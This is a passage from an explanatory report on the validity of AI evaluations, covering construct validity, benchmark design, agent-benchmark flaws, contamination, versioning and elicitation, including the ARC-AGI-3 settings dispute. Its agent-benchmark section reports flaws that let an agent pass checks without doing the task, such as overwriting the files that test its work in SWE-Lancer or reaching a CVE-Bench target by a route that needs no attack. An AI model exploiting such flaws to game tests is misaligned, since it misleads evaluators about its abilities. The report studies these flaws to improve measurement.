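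The first level is the background concept, meaning everything that people understand by the term. For mathematical reasoning, this is broad. It includes both the "problem-solving abilities" that the MATH paper discusses and the possible contributions of AI to mathematical research that the paper on FrontierMath, a much harder test, discusses.

The second is the systematized concept, an explicit definition that connects the idea to something observable. An evaluator might choose "working out the answer to a word problem that needs several steps of basic arithmetic". The evaluator then picks indicators and decides how to combine them. Indicators could include whether the final answer is right, whether each step is right, or how many steps are redundant. All this happens before anyone writes code or collects problems.

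The third level is the measurement instrument, here the word problems, the prompt, the grader and the averaging rule. Applying the instrument to a model produces the fourth level, the measurements. At this point the evaluator needs to say what larger population of problems the items represent, since that determines how far the result generalises.

Finally, the evaluator checks the measurements and the instrument for validity. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence. Some are simple, such as whether the test looks reasonable to an informed person. Others need data, such as whether scores agree with those from other sound tests of the same concept (convergent validity) and whether they correlate with unrelated things, which they should not (discriminant validity). Some mathematics benchmarks have failed the check for discriminant validity because models' scores correlated with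 how often particular numbers appeared in the training data.

Wallach and colleagues criticize AI researchers for usually going straight from the first level to the third. They find some light definition work behind the mathematics benchmarks, but it is incomplete and mixed with decisions about where to get the problems. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between the levels. For example, a definition might mention correct reasoning steps while the grader checks only the final number.

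Separating the levels also lets more people criticize the definition. Without reading the grading code, a mathematics teacher can object that the definition leaves out proof. If the definition exists only in the code, very few people outside machine learning will be able to object to it.

### Starting from the claim

Most people who use a benchmark didn't design it and can't redesign it, so *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing result and works towards the claims it can support. It quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Validity so understood depends on the claim as well as the test, and the same score can support one claim well and another badly.

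The first step is to decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it.

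| Claim based on a high GPQA score | Main evidence needed | Evidence in the GPQA paper |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The items cover those subjects (content validity), and the result holds in other settings (external validity) | Experts wrote the items and did better on them than non-experts, but there is no comparison with other science tests |
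| The model can answer scientific questions in general | The above, and scores predict results on an accepted standard such as graduate exams (criterion validity) | Expert accuracy gives a reference point, but there is no test of prediction |
| The model has general reasoning ability | The above, and scores track reasoning and not memory or subject knowledge (construct validity) | Non-experts with web access took the test, but there is no comparison with other measures of reasoning |

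A fifth form, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the result. An employer who reads a GPQA score as a measure of general reasoning ability might replace staff with an unsuitable system. Results can also affect regulation, since the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator for classifying models by systemic risk.

This approach sometimes lets an evaluator avoid the argument about constructs. If scores on olympiad problems reliably predict scores on a linear algebra exam, they are valid for that purpose even if nobody can say whether they reflect "reasoning" or "pattern recognition".

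Salaudeen and colleagues want claims about constructs to be supported by a nomological network, a map of how constructs relate to one another and to test results. They admit that no explicit map of this kind exists for AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for building one, partly because researchers could do so without first settling whether something called reasoning really exists inside a model. Statistics can help with this. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the expectation that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should converge if they all measure mathematical reasoning, and that the pattern of correlations should distinguish one ability from another. Claims about "general reasoning" based on one benchmark will remain mostly guesses until there is much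 more work like this.

### Two models with the same 80%

Even a plain average depends on assumptions about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026) make this case in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, first posted in 2025. They trace averaging to classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

observed score = true score + error

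The error must average zero and be uncorrelated with the true score. An evaluator who reports only the mean also treats every item as equally informative.

Suppose 80 of the 100 items in the science test require only one skill, S1, choosing and applying the right formula. The other 20 also require S2, converting units. Two models take the test.

| | 80 items needing S1 | 20 items needing S1 and S2 | Average |
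|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 correct | 0 correct | 80% |
| Model Q | 64 correct | 16 correct | 80% |

Classical test theory gives both models the same score. A skill-mastery model, which psychologists call a cognitive diagnostic model, instead treats ability as a list of skills that the test-taker has or lacks. In the version where an item requires all its skills together, the probability of a correct answer is:

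- 1 − s if the model has every skill the item needs, where s is the chance of a slip
- g if it lacks any of them, where g is the chance of a lucky guess or a shortcut

Model P looks like a system that has S1 and lacks S2, with no slips or lucky guesses. Model Q looks like a system that has both skills but slips on a fifth of the items. On a new test where half the items need unit conversion, P should therefore score about 50% and Q about 80%. On a test with no unit conversion, P should get everything right and Q should still score about 80%.

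However, the diagnosis needs some outside knowledge, because Q's results would fit equally well if Q had neither skill and guessed correctly 80% of the time. The evaluator can rule this out by setting an upper limit on g, the probability of a correct guess. Blind guessing on four-option items succeeds 25% of the time, and the chance that it gets at least 16 out of 20 right is below one in a million.

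The same limit makes P's results suspicious. A model that guessed on the 20 harder items would get about five right, and would get none right only about 0.3% of the time. Before deciding that P can't convert units, the evaluator should check whether it refused those items or whether the grading program failed to read its answers. A score of zero would not be surprising if the items required free answers.

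The evaluator could test the diagnosis directly by giving P the converted units and seeing whether it then solved the problems. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) runs this kind of experiment, measuring a model's performance on a task without help, with correct prerequisite results, and with deliberately corrupted ones.

Jo and Wilson tried four theories on real data, using seven open models and eight tasks with reworded versions of the items. Averaging and item response theory, which accounts for item difficulty, generally ranked the models in the same order. Two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. One of them included world knowledge as a separate skill and attributed many of the failures to it, so the models scored markedly higher on social reasoning even though their answers were the same. Jo and Wilson don't say which set of skills is right, and their experiment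 couldn't have shown it.

They also doubt that a model's errors are random in the way these theories assume. Wording, settings and earlier conversation can all push scores in a particular direction. A benchmark usually has one wording per item, often from the same few writers, so adding more items in the same style won't necessarily cancel the effect.

Their remedy is a form for evaluators to fill in, which they too call an Evaluation Card. It has four entries:

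1. What a higher score should mean.
2. Whether the tasks share an underlying structure, such as a set of skills.
3. Which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over, and which stayed fixed.
4. Whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory of capability.

The second entry would have shown the difference between P and Q. The fourth is the most demanding, and Jo and Wilson ask for it only where feasible.

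### What 445 benchmarks did

The best evidence on how benchmark designers handle these matters is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The articles came from an initial pool of 46,114, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced the pool to 2,189 and a language model screened those down to 522, which 29 expert reviewers read to select the final 445.

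The reviewers recorded how each article dealt with the phenomenon (the construct), the task, the metric and the claims. One reviewer read each article, and a second converted the notes into fixed categories. The team repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen articles and found a mean kappa of 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, two reviewers with that kappa would agree about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore reliable enough to show large gaps but not precise to the decimal place.

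Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which is about 37% of all the articles. Bean and colleagues later apply the 47.8% to all benchmarks, which overstates the share. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, so a single average could hide a difference like the one between P and Q.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most (81.3%) relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer for scoring, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half the articles (53.4%) presented any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with others on a similar phenomenon. These figures count any evidence, including weak evidence such as an author's suggestion that the design captured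 users' intentions better.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist, and applied them to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judged GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but were less comfortable with interpreting its scores as a measure of "logical reasoning". They also noted that models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same type, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training.

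The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops in 2024. It may not describe the newest tests of agents well.

### How much theory a routine test needs

Developers may run the same benchmark on every new version of a model, mainly to see whether the latest change helped. Jo and Wilson acknowledge the view that such tests are engineering tools, so a quick, familiar number is good enough. Wallach and colleagues report hearing similar objections, including that people have no time or budget to consult social scientists.

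The objection holds for the most demanding parts of these proposals. A nomological network could take years of work by many groups, and a skill-mastery model needs a defensible map from every item to the skills it tests. A team comparing two versions of its own model needs neither, which Salaudeen and colleagues' approach supports because it requires less evidence for a narrow claim.

Writing down the assumptions takes much less work. Wallach and colleagues reply that people who have already thought about their assumptions should not find this difficult. They don't require users of the framework to consult a social scientist, though they recommend doing so for high-stakes measurements. Bean and colleagues let designers skip items on their checklist if they explain why. The effort is easier to justify when a routine test score is presented to the public as evidence of a broader capability.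 Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a developer that presented GPQA under the heading of graduate-level reasoning.

A minimal statement could begin with the template in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, which describes any measurement as the amount of a concept in a population of instances. It should also say what counts as success and under what conditions, which other skills the items require, what the definition leaves out, and what evidence links the score to any broader claim. For the science test and its score of 73%, five sentences would be enough:

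> The score estimates the share of school physics problems that the model answers correctly at the first attempt, with low reasoning effort and no tools. An answer counts as correct if the model chooses the right option, regardless of its working. Twenty of the 100 items also require unit conversion, and we report those separately. The test does not cover experiments or problems with diagrams. We have not compared the scores with those from any other physics test, so they do not support claims about scientific reasoning in general.

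## Describing the task and the test items

The sample statement for the science test counts an answer as correct if the model chooses the right option. If the teachers removed the options, the same 100 questions would make a harder test. A model that could work out 64 of the answers and guessed blindly at the other 36 would score 64% without options. With four options per question, it would score about 73%, because a quarter of its guesses would be right.

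The real gap could be wider, since a model can also try each option in turn or rule out the implausible ones. McCaslin and colleagues warn that multiple-choice items may also contain patterns that hint at the right answer, and that scores on them may correlate poorly with scores on open questions. However, they note that some designers have found tests where any number of options may be right to be harder than open questions, where a model can make up for limited knowledge by writing well.

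Open answers move some of the difficulty to the grader. For question 41, someone has to decide whether "9.9", "10" and "about ten metres a second" all count. The grading rule may reject good answers if it is too strict, or reward bluffing if it is too lenient. Readers therefore need to know the answer format, the number of any options, and the rule for accepting open answers.

### Three tests called ProtocolQA

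ProtocolQA's format has changed while its name has stayed mostly the same. The research organisation FutureHouse released it in 2024 as part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks. Each item contains a laboratory protocol with a deliberate error and a description of the bad result, and the test-taker must say how to fix the procedure. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) explain in *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, that the original multiple-choice format was a concession to make grading easier.

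For the o3 and o4-mini model report, OpenAI (2025) converted 108 of the questions to an open-ended, short-answer format. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and laboratory experience also answered this version. The median expert scored 42% and the expert consensus 54%. No model reached the consensus score, and the only one to match or beat the median was a version of o3 that could browse the web and lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

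Those two human scores apply only to the open-ended version. Comparing another model's multiple-choice score of, say, 60% with the 54% would suggest that the model had beaten the experts, but the experts took a harder test. OpenAI helped by labelling its version "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" and giving the number of items, but it didn't state in its description of the test whether the 108 items were the full set or how it graded the short answers.

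A third test, ProtocolQA2, has 125 new items. It uses longer protocols, and for some items the model has to find the error in a published document such as a PDF. Across all the task families that the two suites share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues removed the answer options but also changed the material and the context, so the drop doesn't show the effect of the format alone. To isolate that effect, an evaluator would have to give the same model the same items in both formats.

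### Steps and turns

A task with more steps gives a model more chances to fail. If an agent completes each step with probability 0.95, independently, and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). LABBench2 tests the effect of added steps by using the same 101 scientific figures in three conditions. The model gets the figure itself, the whole paper containing it, or neither, in which case it must find the paper first. Accuracy fell from each condition to the next.

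Results also depend on who works out the steps. Carro and colleagues distinguish tasks where the system defines its own intermediate steps from tasks where a person dictates them. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cybersecurity tests for o3, a model had to break into a simulated network resembling that of a small online shop. The evaluators ran the test 30 times in each of three ways: with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the code for the solution. No model succeeded in the first two, even when a success in any of 12 attempts would have counted. With the code, o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly often at the first attempt. A report that left out the help given would have badly overstated or understated o3's ability to attack this network, depending on which result it included.

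Turns are different from steps. In a single-turn task, the model receives one message and replies once. In a multi-turn task, the model receives a response and replies again, so its next input depends on what it just said, and two models that start from the same item may soon face different problems. Readers need to know how many turns the evaluator allowed, whether a script, a person or another model responded to the model being tested, and whether those responses revealed that an answer was wrong. This last detail can matter a lot because being told to try again is a substantial hint.

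### Where the items come from

Most test items are invented. For ProtocolQA2, contracted biologists planted an error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and then wrote a question about it. They chose errors that would cause an unambiguously bad result, so each item has a clear answer. Real laboratory problems often have several possible causes, or a cause that no one finds.

Test items can also be collected from actual work. *K-Bench* (2026) uses requests that scientists send to an AI agent, and describes a similar benchmark from the software company Benchling, whose items come from edits scientists made to published protocols. Both benchmarks are more realistic but lack a clean answer key. It would not be contradictory or surprising for a system to score high on invented items and low on collected ones.

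Where the answers come from matters as much as where the questions come from. If 5% of the answers in the science test's key were wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score 95%. McCaslin and colleagues ask evaluators to report who wrote the answer key or grading rubric, what qualifications they had, whether anyone checked it independently, and what happened to items the checkers disagreed on.

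The number of items affects how precise a score can be, but a large number can overstate that precision when many items are variants of the same question. For one part of LABBench2, a biologist wrote 20 question templates about DNA and protein sequences, and the team expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences, for a total of 400 items. A model that misunderstands one template can lose 20 items, or five percentage points. For some purposes this is closer to a test with 20 questions than to one with 400, and readers can only know that if the designers describe how they built it. McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators who run only part of a test to report the size of the original and how they selected the items.

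A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of easy and hard items, so reporting results separately for each difficulty level is more informative. OpenAI tested o3 on more than 100 public hacking challenges, counting a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The model solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones. If 80% of the challenges had been at high-school level and the rest evenly split between the other two levels, the overall score would have been 84%. With 80% at professional level, it would have been 63%. Items that every model solves, or that none solves, do not help to compare models, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to check for them before choosing a benchmark.

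Language and date get less attention than they should. A translated item is a new item, because translation can remove a clue or make a word ambiguous, and the model may also be weaker in the second language. If the teachers issued their science test in Swahili, a lower score could be due to weak physics, weak Swahili or a poor translation. Readers should know who translated the items and whether anyone rechecked the answers. They should also know when the items were written and when the evaluator ran them, since answers go out of date and solutions get posted online.

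### Extra details for agent tasks

An agent acts on something, such as a website or a folder of code, so the description has to cover much more than the question. The most useful guide is the checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a study of 17 popular agent benchmarks. The checklist starts from task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent should be able to complete the task if and only if it has the capability under test. Outcome validity means that the check should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. No real task meets the first condition perfectly, but comparing a task with it is a good way to look for faults.

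The checklist and the other guidance suggest what a reader should find in the description of an agent task:

- **Tools.** The evaluator should name the tools and their versions, and say whether outside services limited the agent's requests or failed during the run.
- **Environment.** Each task should start from a clean state that the designers have frozen, and the agent should have no way to reach the answers.
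- **Internet access.** An agent with a browser may find a solution instead of working one out.
- **Limits on time.** A deadline can turn a test of ability into a test of speed, including the speed of the machine. Time limits are missing from the checklist's ten checks on task validity, which seems an oversight.
- **Check for success.** This might be a set of software tests, a comparison with a stored answer, or an inspection of the final state of the environment. Designers should show that it accepts every valid solution and rejects invalid ones.

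Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten open-source benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effects of these problems.

| Benchmark | What was wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the deliberately impossible tasks | 38% for doing nothing |
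| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the files that test its work | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers fed to the code but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Text matching ignores extra material, and nobody validated the model used as grader | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
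| OSWorld (using a computer, Chrome browser tasks) | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

An agent that returned empty replies scored higher on τ-bench's airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Those tasks included requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the correct outcome is to leave the booking unchanged. The benchmark checked only whether the booking had changed, so an agent that had crashed would pass these tasks just as an agent that understood the rules would.

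The figures in the table measure different things. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores that a useless or dishonest agent could get. It would be wrong to subtract 38 points from every published τ-bench result, because a good agent that declined the impossible requests deserved the credit. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures are more directly damaging because they concern code and an agent that other researchers had already reported on. The count of seven out of ten gives a two-point flaw the same weight as a 100-point flaw. The proportion also may not hold for agent benchmarks in general, because these were popular benchmarks chosen to cover different kinds of task.

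Such flaws are sometimes easy to find. While revising CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents succeeded at one type of attack in every trial run. The agents could reach the target server by a route that required no attack, and closing it cut success rates by 10 points. For another type, the check searched the database log for a "sleep" command, which showed that the agent had written the command but not that the database had executed it. This error had inflated scores by 32.5 points.

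### When the model has seen the test

Contamination is overlap between a test and the model's training data. A contaminated score may partly measure memory. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an example from 2023 in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. If old and new problems were equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes falling among the old ones would be 1 in 184,756. But the new problems might have been harder, so a comparison like this needs items of matched difficulty.

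Contamination doesn't require an exact copy. OpenAI points out that ProtocolQA Open-Ended carries some risk of contamination because people have discussed the original benchmark online, even if a model can't look up the answers directly. NAAIMES adds that training on a benchmark's format alone may raise scores.

"Contamination" can also mean that a model with a browser finds the answer during the test. OpenAI uses the word this way, while CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more helpfully calls this "solution contamination". For its hacking challenges, OpenAI avoided this problem by plotting only the results without browsing, but removing the browser doesn't address contamination in the first sense.

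Developers are best placed to report training overlap because they have the training data. Carro and colleagues cite proposals that developers publish overlap statistics alongside their scores. A useful statement would include how the developer searched for matches, what share of the test items matched, and how the model did on the rest. "We removed benchmark data from training" is much weaker, because the developer may have searched only for exact text, which would miss translations and paraphrases.

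Outside evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence of whether a model trained on the test items. They can report when each item first appeared in public, when the model's training data ends, and whether the model does worse on newer items. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends that benchmark designers add a globally unique identifier to the items or encrypt them. Developers can then filter out web pages that contain the identifier, but they will miss copies of the items that omit it. *BetterBench* also recommends including a task that detects whether a model has trained on the test. A negative result from any of these methods is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model never saw the items.

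### Publishing the items or keeping them secret

The obvious remedy is to keep the items secret. OpenAI described one set of biology questions as uncontaminated because it had created them with a partner and never published them. The cost is that outsiders cannot check whether the questions are any good. (Questions about weapons raise the separate problem that the items themselves may be dangerous.)

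Truong and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a benchmark's content (the questions, answers and scoring rules) private, but publish its design (the construct and the evidence of validity). They follow the example of the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They also borrow an argument from economics that developers who don't know exactly what a test will reward have to spread their effort over several skills instead of perfecting one.

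Secrecy is sensible for the questions but goes too far for the scoring rules. The flaws in SWE-Lancer and KernelBench were in the code that ran and scored the tests, and a published description of what the benchmarks were meant to measure would not have revealed them. Zhu and colleagues could examine this code because the benchmarks were open source, and their checklist encourages designers to release both data and code, with protection against contamination. Publishing the scoring code and a few sample items would allow much of this scrutiny while keeping most of the test secret.

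Test questions are also hard to keep secret in AI evaluations. To test a model through a company's service, an evaluator has to send it every question, and the company may keep a copy. A private test set is therefore fully private only until its first use, unless the company agrees not to log the questions or hands over the model. NIST (2026) is trying the second approach in its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Data owners submit unpublished test sets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme began in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, so it's too early to know whether the leading companies will submit their best systems.

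### Version numbers

All these changes result in different tests with the same name. Even careful evaluators change their tests. When the research nonprofit METR assessed o3 in 2025, it used an updated set of tasks, and OpenAI's report warned readers that the results were not directly comparable with METR's earlier ones. A version number in the test's name would alert readers to such changes even in tables and headlines that leave out the notes.

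NAAIMES suggests numbering versions of an evaluation as software does, with names such as Evaluation_v1.0.0. The first number changes when the design changes significantly, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. If the teachers corrected a wrong answer in their key, ScienceTest_v1.0.0 would become v1.0.1. Adding ten questions would make it v1.1.0, and removing the answer options would make it v2.0.0.

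The scheme can mislead people about which scores they can compare. In software, a change in the third number normally means that users can carry on as before. In a benchmark, a bug fix may change scores more than a redesign does, as the 32.5-point change in CVE-Bench shows. Designers could re-run a few models after every fix and publish the difference, or change the first number whenever a fix could noticeably alter scores.

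A version number is not enough to identify a test in two cases. A benchmark that relies on live websites can change without anyone editing it, as OSWorld did, so its results also need the date of the run. When an evaluator adapts someone else's test, the original designers' numbering doesn't cover the new version, so it needs its own name, along with the name and version of the original.

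## Describing the system tested and how its performance was elicited

An evaluation result depends on the system tested as well as the version of the benchmark. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% on the same benchmark because the evaluator ran the model with two different pieces of software. Readers need to know which system the evaluator tested, under what conditions, and how much work went into getting good answers from it.

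### Which model it was

A system's identity conditions, as Carro and colleagues call them, start with its name and version. A product name is rarely enough to identify a system. For example, OpenAI has released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and people call either one "Astra". Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training, and sometimes let outsiders test them before releasing the model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and labelled its benchmark scores "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2". Those scores apply to the released GPT-5.5 only if OpenAI made no important changes after that checkpoint.

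Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, also produces a different system. UK AISI lists it as one way evaluators can explore what a model can do. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on biology questions should report the score under a new name, since users of the original model won't get that performance.

Quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters with less precision, is harder to see from outside. A quantised model needs less memory and costs less to run, but its answers can be worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) treats quantisation as part of how a provider serves a model. It arguably belongs with the identity conditions, because it changes the numbers the model computes with. Either way, the evaluator should name the provider and give any known details of the quantisation.

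To catch a badly served model, NAAIMES suggests running an exploratory set of two to five items and comparing the result with published scores. Five items will expose a model that produces gibberish, but they are far too few to detect a 20-point drop in accuracy. A healthy model that gets 80% of items right will miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time, and a degraded one that gets 60% right will miss no more than one about 34% of the time.

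### What can change between two runs

The table lists the main parts of the operational context, mostly taken from NAAIMES and from Carro and colleagues.

| Condition | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling settings | Temperature and any limits on which tokens the model may choose | Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests |
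| Reasoning effort | The level chosen for each model | More effort usually improves scores, by an amount that depends on the subject |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time, money and attempts | A model may fail only because it ran out |
| Tools | Each tool, and whether the internet was on | A tool may do part of the task |
| Scaffold | The software, its version and what it keeps in memory | An agent that loses its earlier work has to repeat it |
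| Safeguards | Which were on, and any attempts to get round them | A refusal can look like an inability |

Two developers can use the name "high effort" for very different amounts of computation. Tokens, hours and dollars are easier to compare, although prices change and different models divide text into tokens differently.

### Elicitation as an experiment

Elicitation can involve rewriting the prompt, adding tools, choosing the best of several answers, or having several copies of a model criticise one another. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such methods can match the improvement from a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. An evaluator who sends each question once with a plain prompt may therefore seriously underestimate what a model can do.

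NAAIMES defines elicitation as bringing out capabilities at the level relevant to the evaluation's objective, so the aim isn't always to find the highest possible score. A company testing how a model will serve its customers should tune the model as much as it would in practice. A safety team has to consider who might misuse the model, and AISI notes that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, expertise and computing resources.

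AISI's protocol treats elicitation as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, and run a pilot. They look for and fix egregious failures, try the available prompting techniques, and report both what worked and what didn't.

NAAIMES adds a way to divide the test items into three sets with no items in common:

- The exploratory set has a few items, for reading the model's replies and experimenting by hand.
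- The tuning set typically has 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings.
- The evaluation set typically has 20–30%, for producing the published score after tuning has finished.

For the invented science test of 100 questions, an evaluator might randomly assign 4 items to exploration, 72 to tuning and 24 to evaluation. While reading the four exploratory replies, the evaluator notices that the model sometimes ends with "so C" where the grading program expects a line reading "Answer: C". The log of the whole exercise could look like this:

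| Run | Items | Change | Reason | Correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuning | None | Baseline | 50 of 72 | – |
| 2 | Tuning | Reminder about the answer line | Program missed correct replies | 54 of 72 | Keep |
| 3 | Tuning | Five solved examples added | Might clarify the task | 53 of 72 | Discard |
| 4 | Tuning | High reasoning effort | Errors in longer calculations | 60 of 72 | Keep |
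| 5 | Evaluation | None | Final result | 19 of 24 | Publish 79% |

The log shows that higher effort accounted for most of the improvement and that the solved examples made no clear difference. If the evaluator tests a second model, readers can compare the two logs to see whether both models got the same amount of attention. NAAIMES also calls for labelling each run by purpose, so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for a final one, and for keeping the model version, provider, settings and exact code version with the results. The STREAM reporting standard of McCaslin and colleagues also calls for elicitation details.

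The split makes the published score less precise. If the model's true success rate is 73%, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about nine percentage points with 24 items and between four and five with all 100. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more, so a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. On a small test, an evaluator who only wants to compare three or four prompts should probably also tune on fewer items and keep more for the final score. Tuning on a different but similar test would be better still.

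### How tuning on the test inflates a score

Suppose the evaluator skips the split, tries 20 prompts on all 100 items and publishes the best result. Suppose also that the model has an independent 70% chance of getting each item right, whichever prompt is used. The 20 scores will vary by chance, and the highest will be about 78% on average. On 100 new items, the winning prompt's expected score would be only 70%. In practice, luck would usually inflate the best score less, because the same items tend to be easy or hard with every prompt.

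An evaluator who reads the failed answers may also write hints for those particular questions. For example, a reminder that the mass of a block on a frictionless slope doesn't affect its speed would help with question 41 but with very few others.

An extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game using a scaffold hand-built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score reflected the scaffold builders' work at least as much as the model's ability to learn new games.

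An evaluator can also select results without changing a prompt. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on each game, reran any game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, and the 99% may fairly describe what their combined system can do when someone checks its scores and gives it a second try. However, it isn't the score of either model alone, and keeping the higher of two results can raise the average but not lower it.

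The evaluation set loses its value in the same way if the evaluator uses it more than once. If the evaluator finds the 79% on the science test disappointing, changes the prompt and tries again, the 24 items have become tuning items.

### The same settings or the best settings

Evaluators who elicit performance honestly can still disagree about whether to give every model the same settings or the settings that suit it best. ARC-AGI-3 has become the clearest case of this dispute. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, gets no instructions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on the squared ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25%. A model that forgets something and has to rediscover it uses extra actions, which lowers its score sharply.

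The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, chose a plain setup because it wanted to measure the model's own general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a specific task.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises long conversations. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

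OpenAI argued that it trains and sells its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so evaluators should use those settings when comparing models. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI was right that identical settings don't necessarily make a comparison fair, since discarding the reasoning does more harm to a model that depends on it. But "best settings" needs a limit, or each developer could add tools built for the test. Retained reasoning and compaction are general features that work on any long task, so they are much easier to defend than the hand-built scaffold that scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

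ARC Prize now publishes results from two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and compacts long conversations. The November figures come from two posts by the blogger thezvi: *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize's verified results, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

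| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |

Fable 5.2 ranks first with the Standard setup, almost nine points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but last with the Provider Adapter, just over two points behind that model.

The gap with the adapter deserves less weight than the other. With the adapter, all four models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room to tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across six levels of reasoning effort, and the highest level didn't produce the highest score. A two-point difference between companies could therefore easily come from the choice of effort level or from chance. The adapter scores are good evidence that all these models can play the games almost perfectly, but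 they are poor evidence about which model is best.

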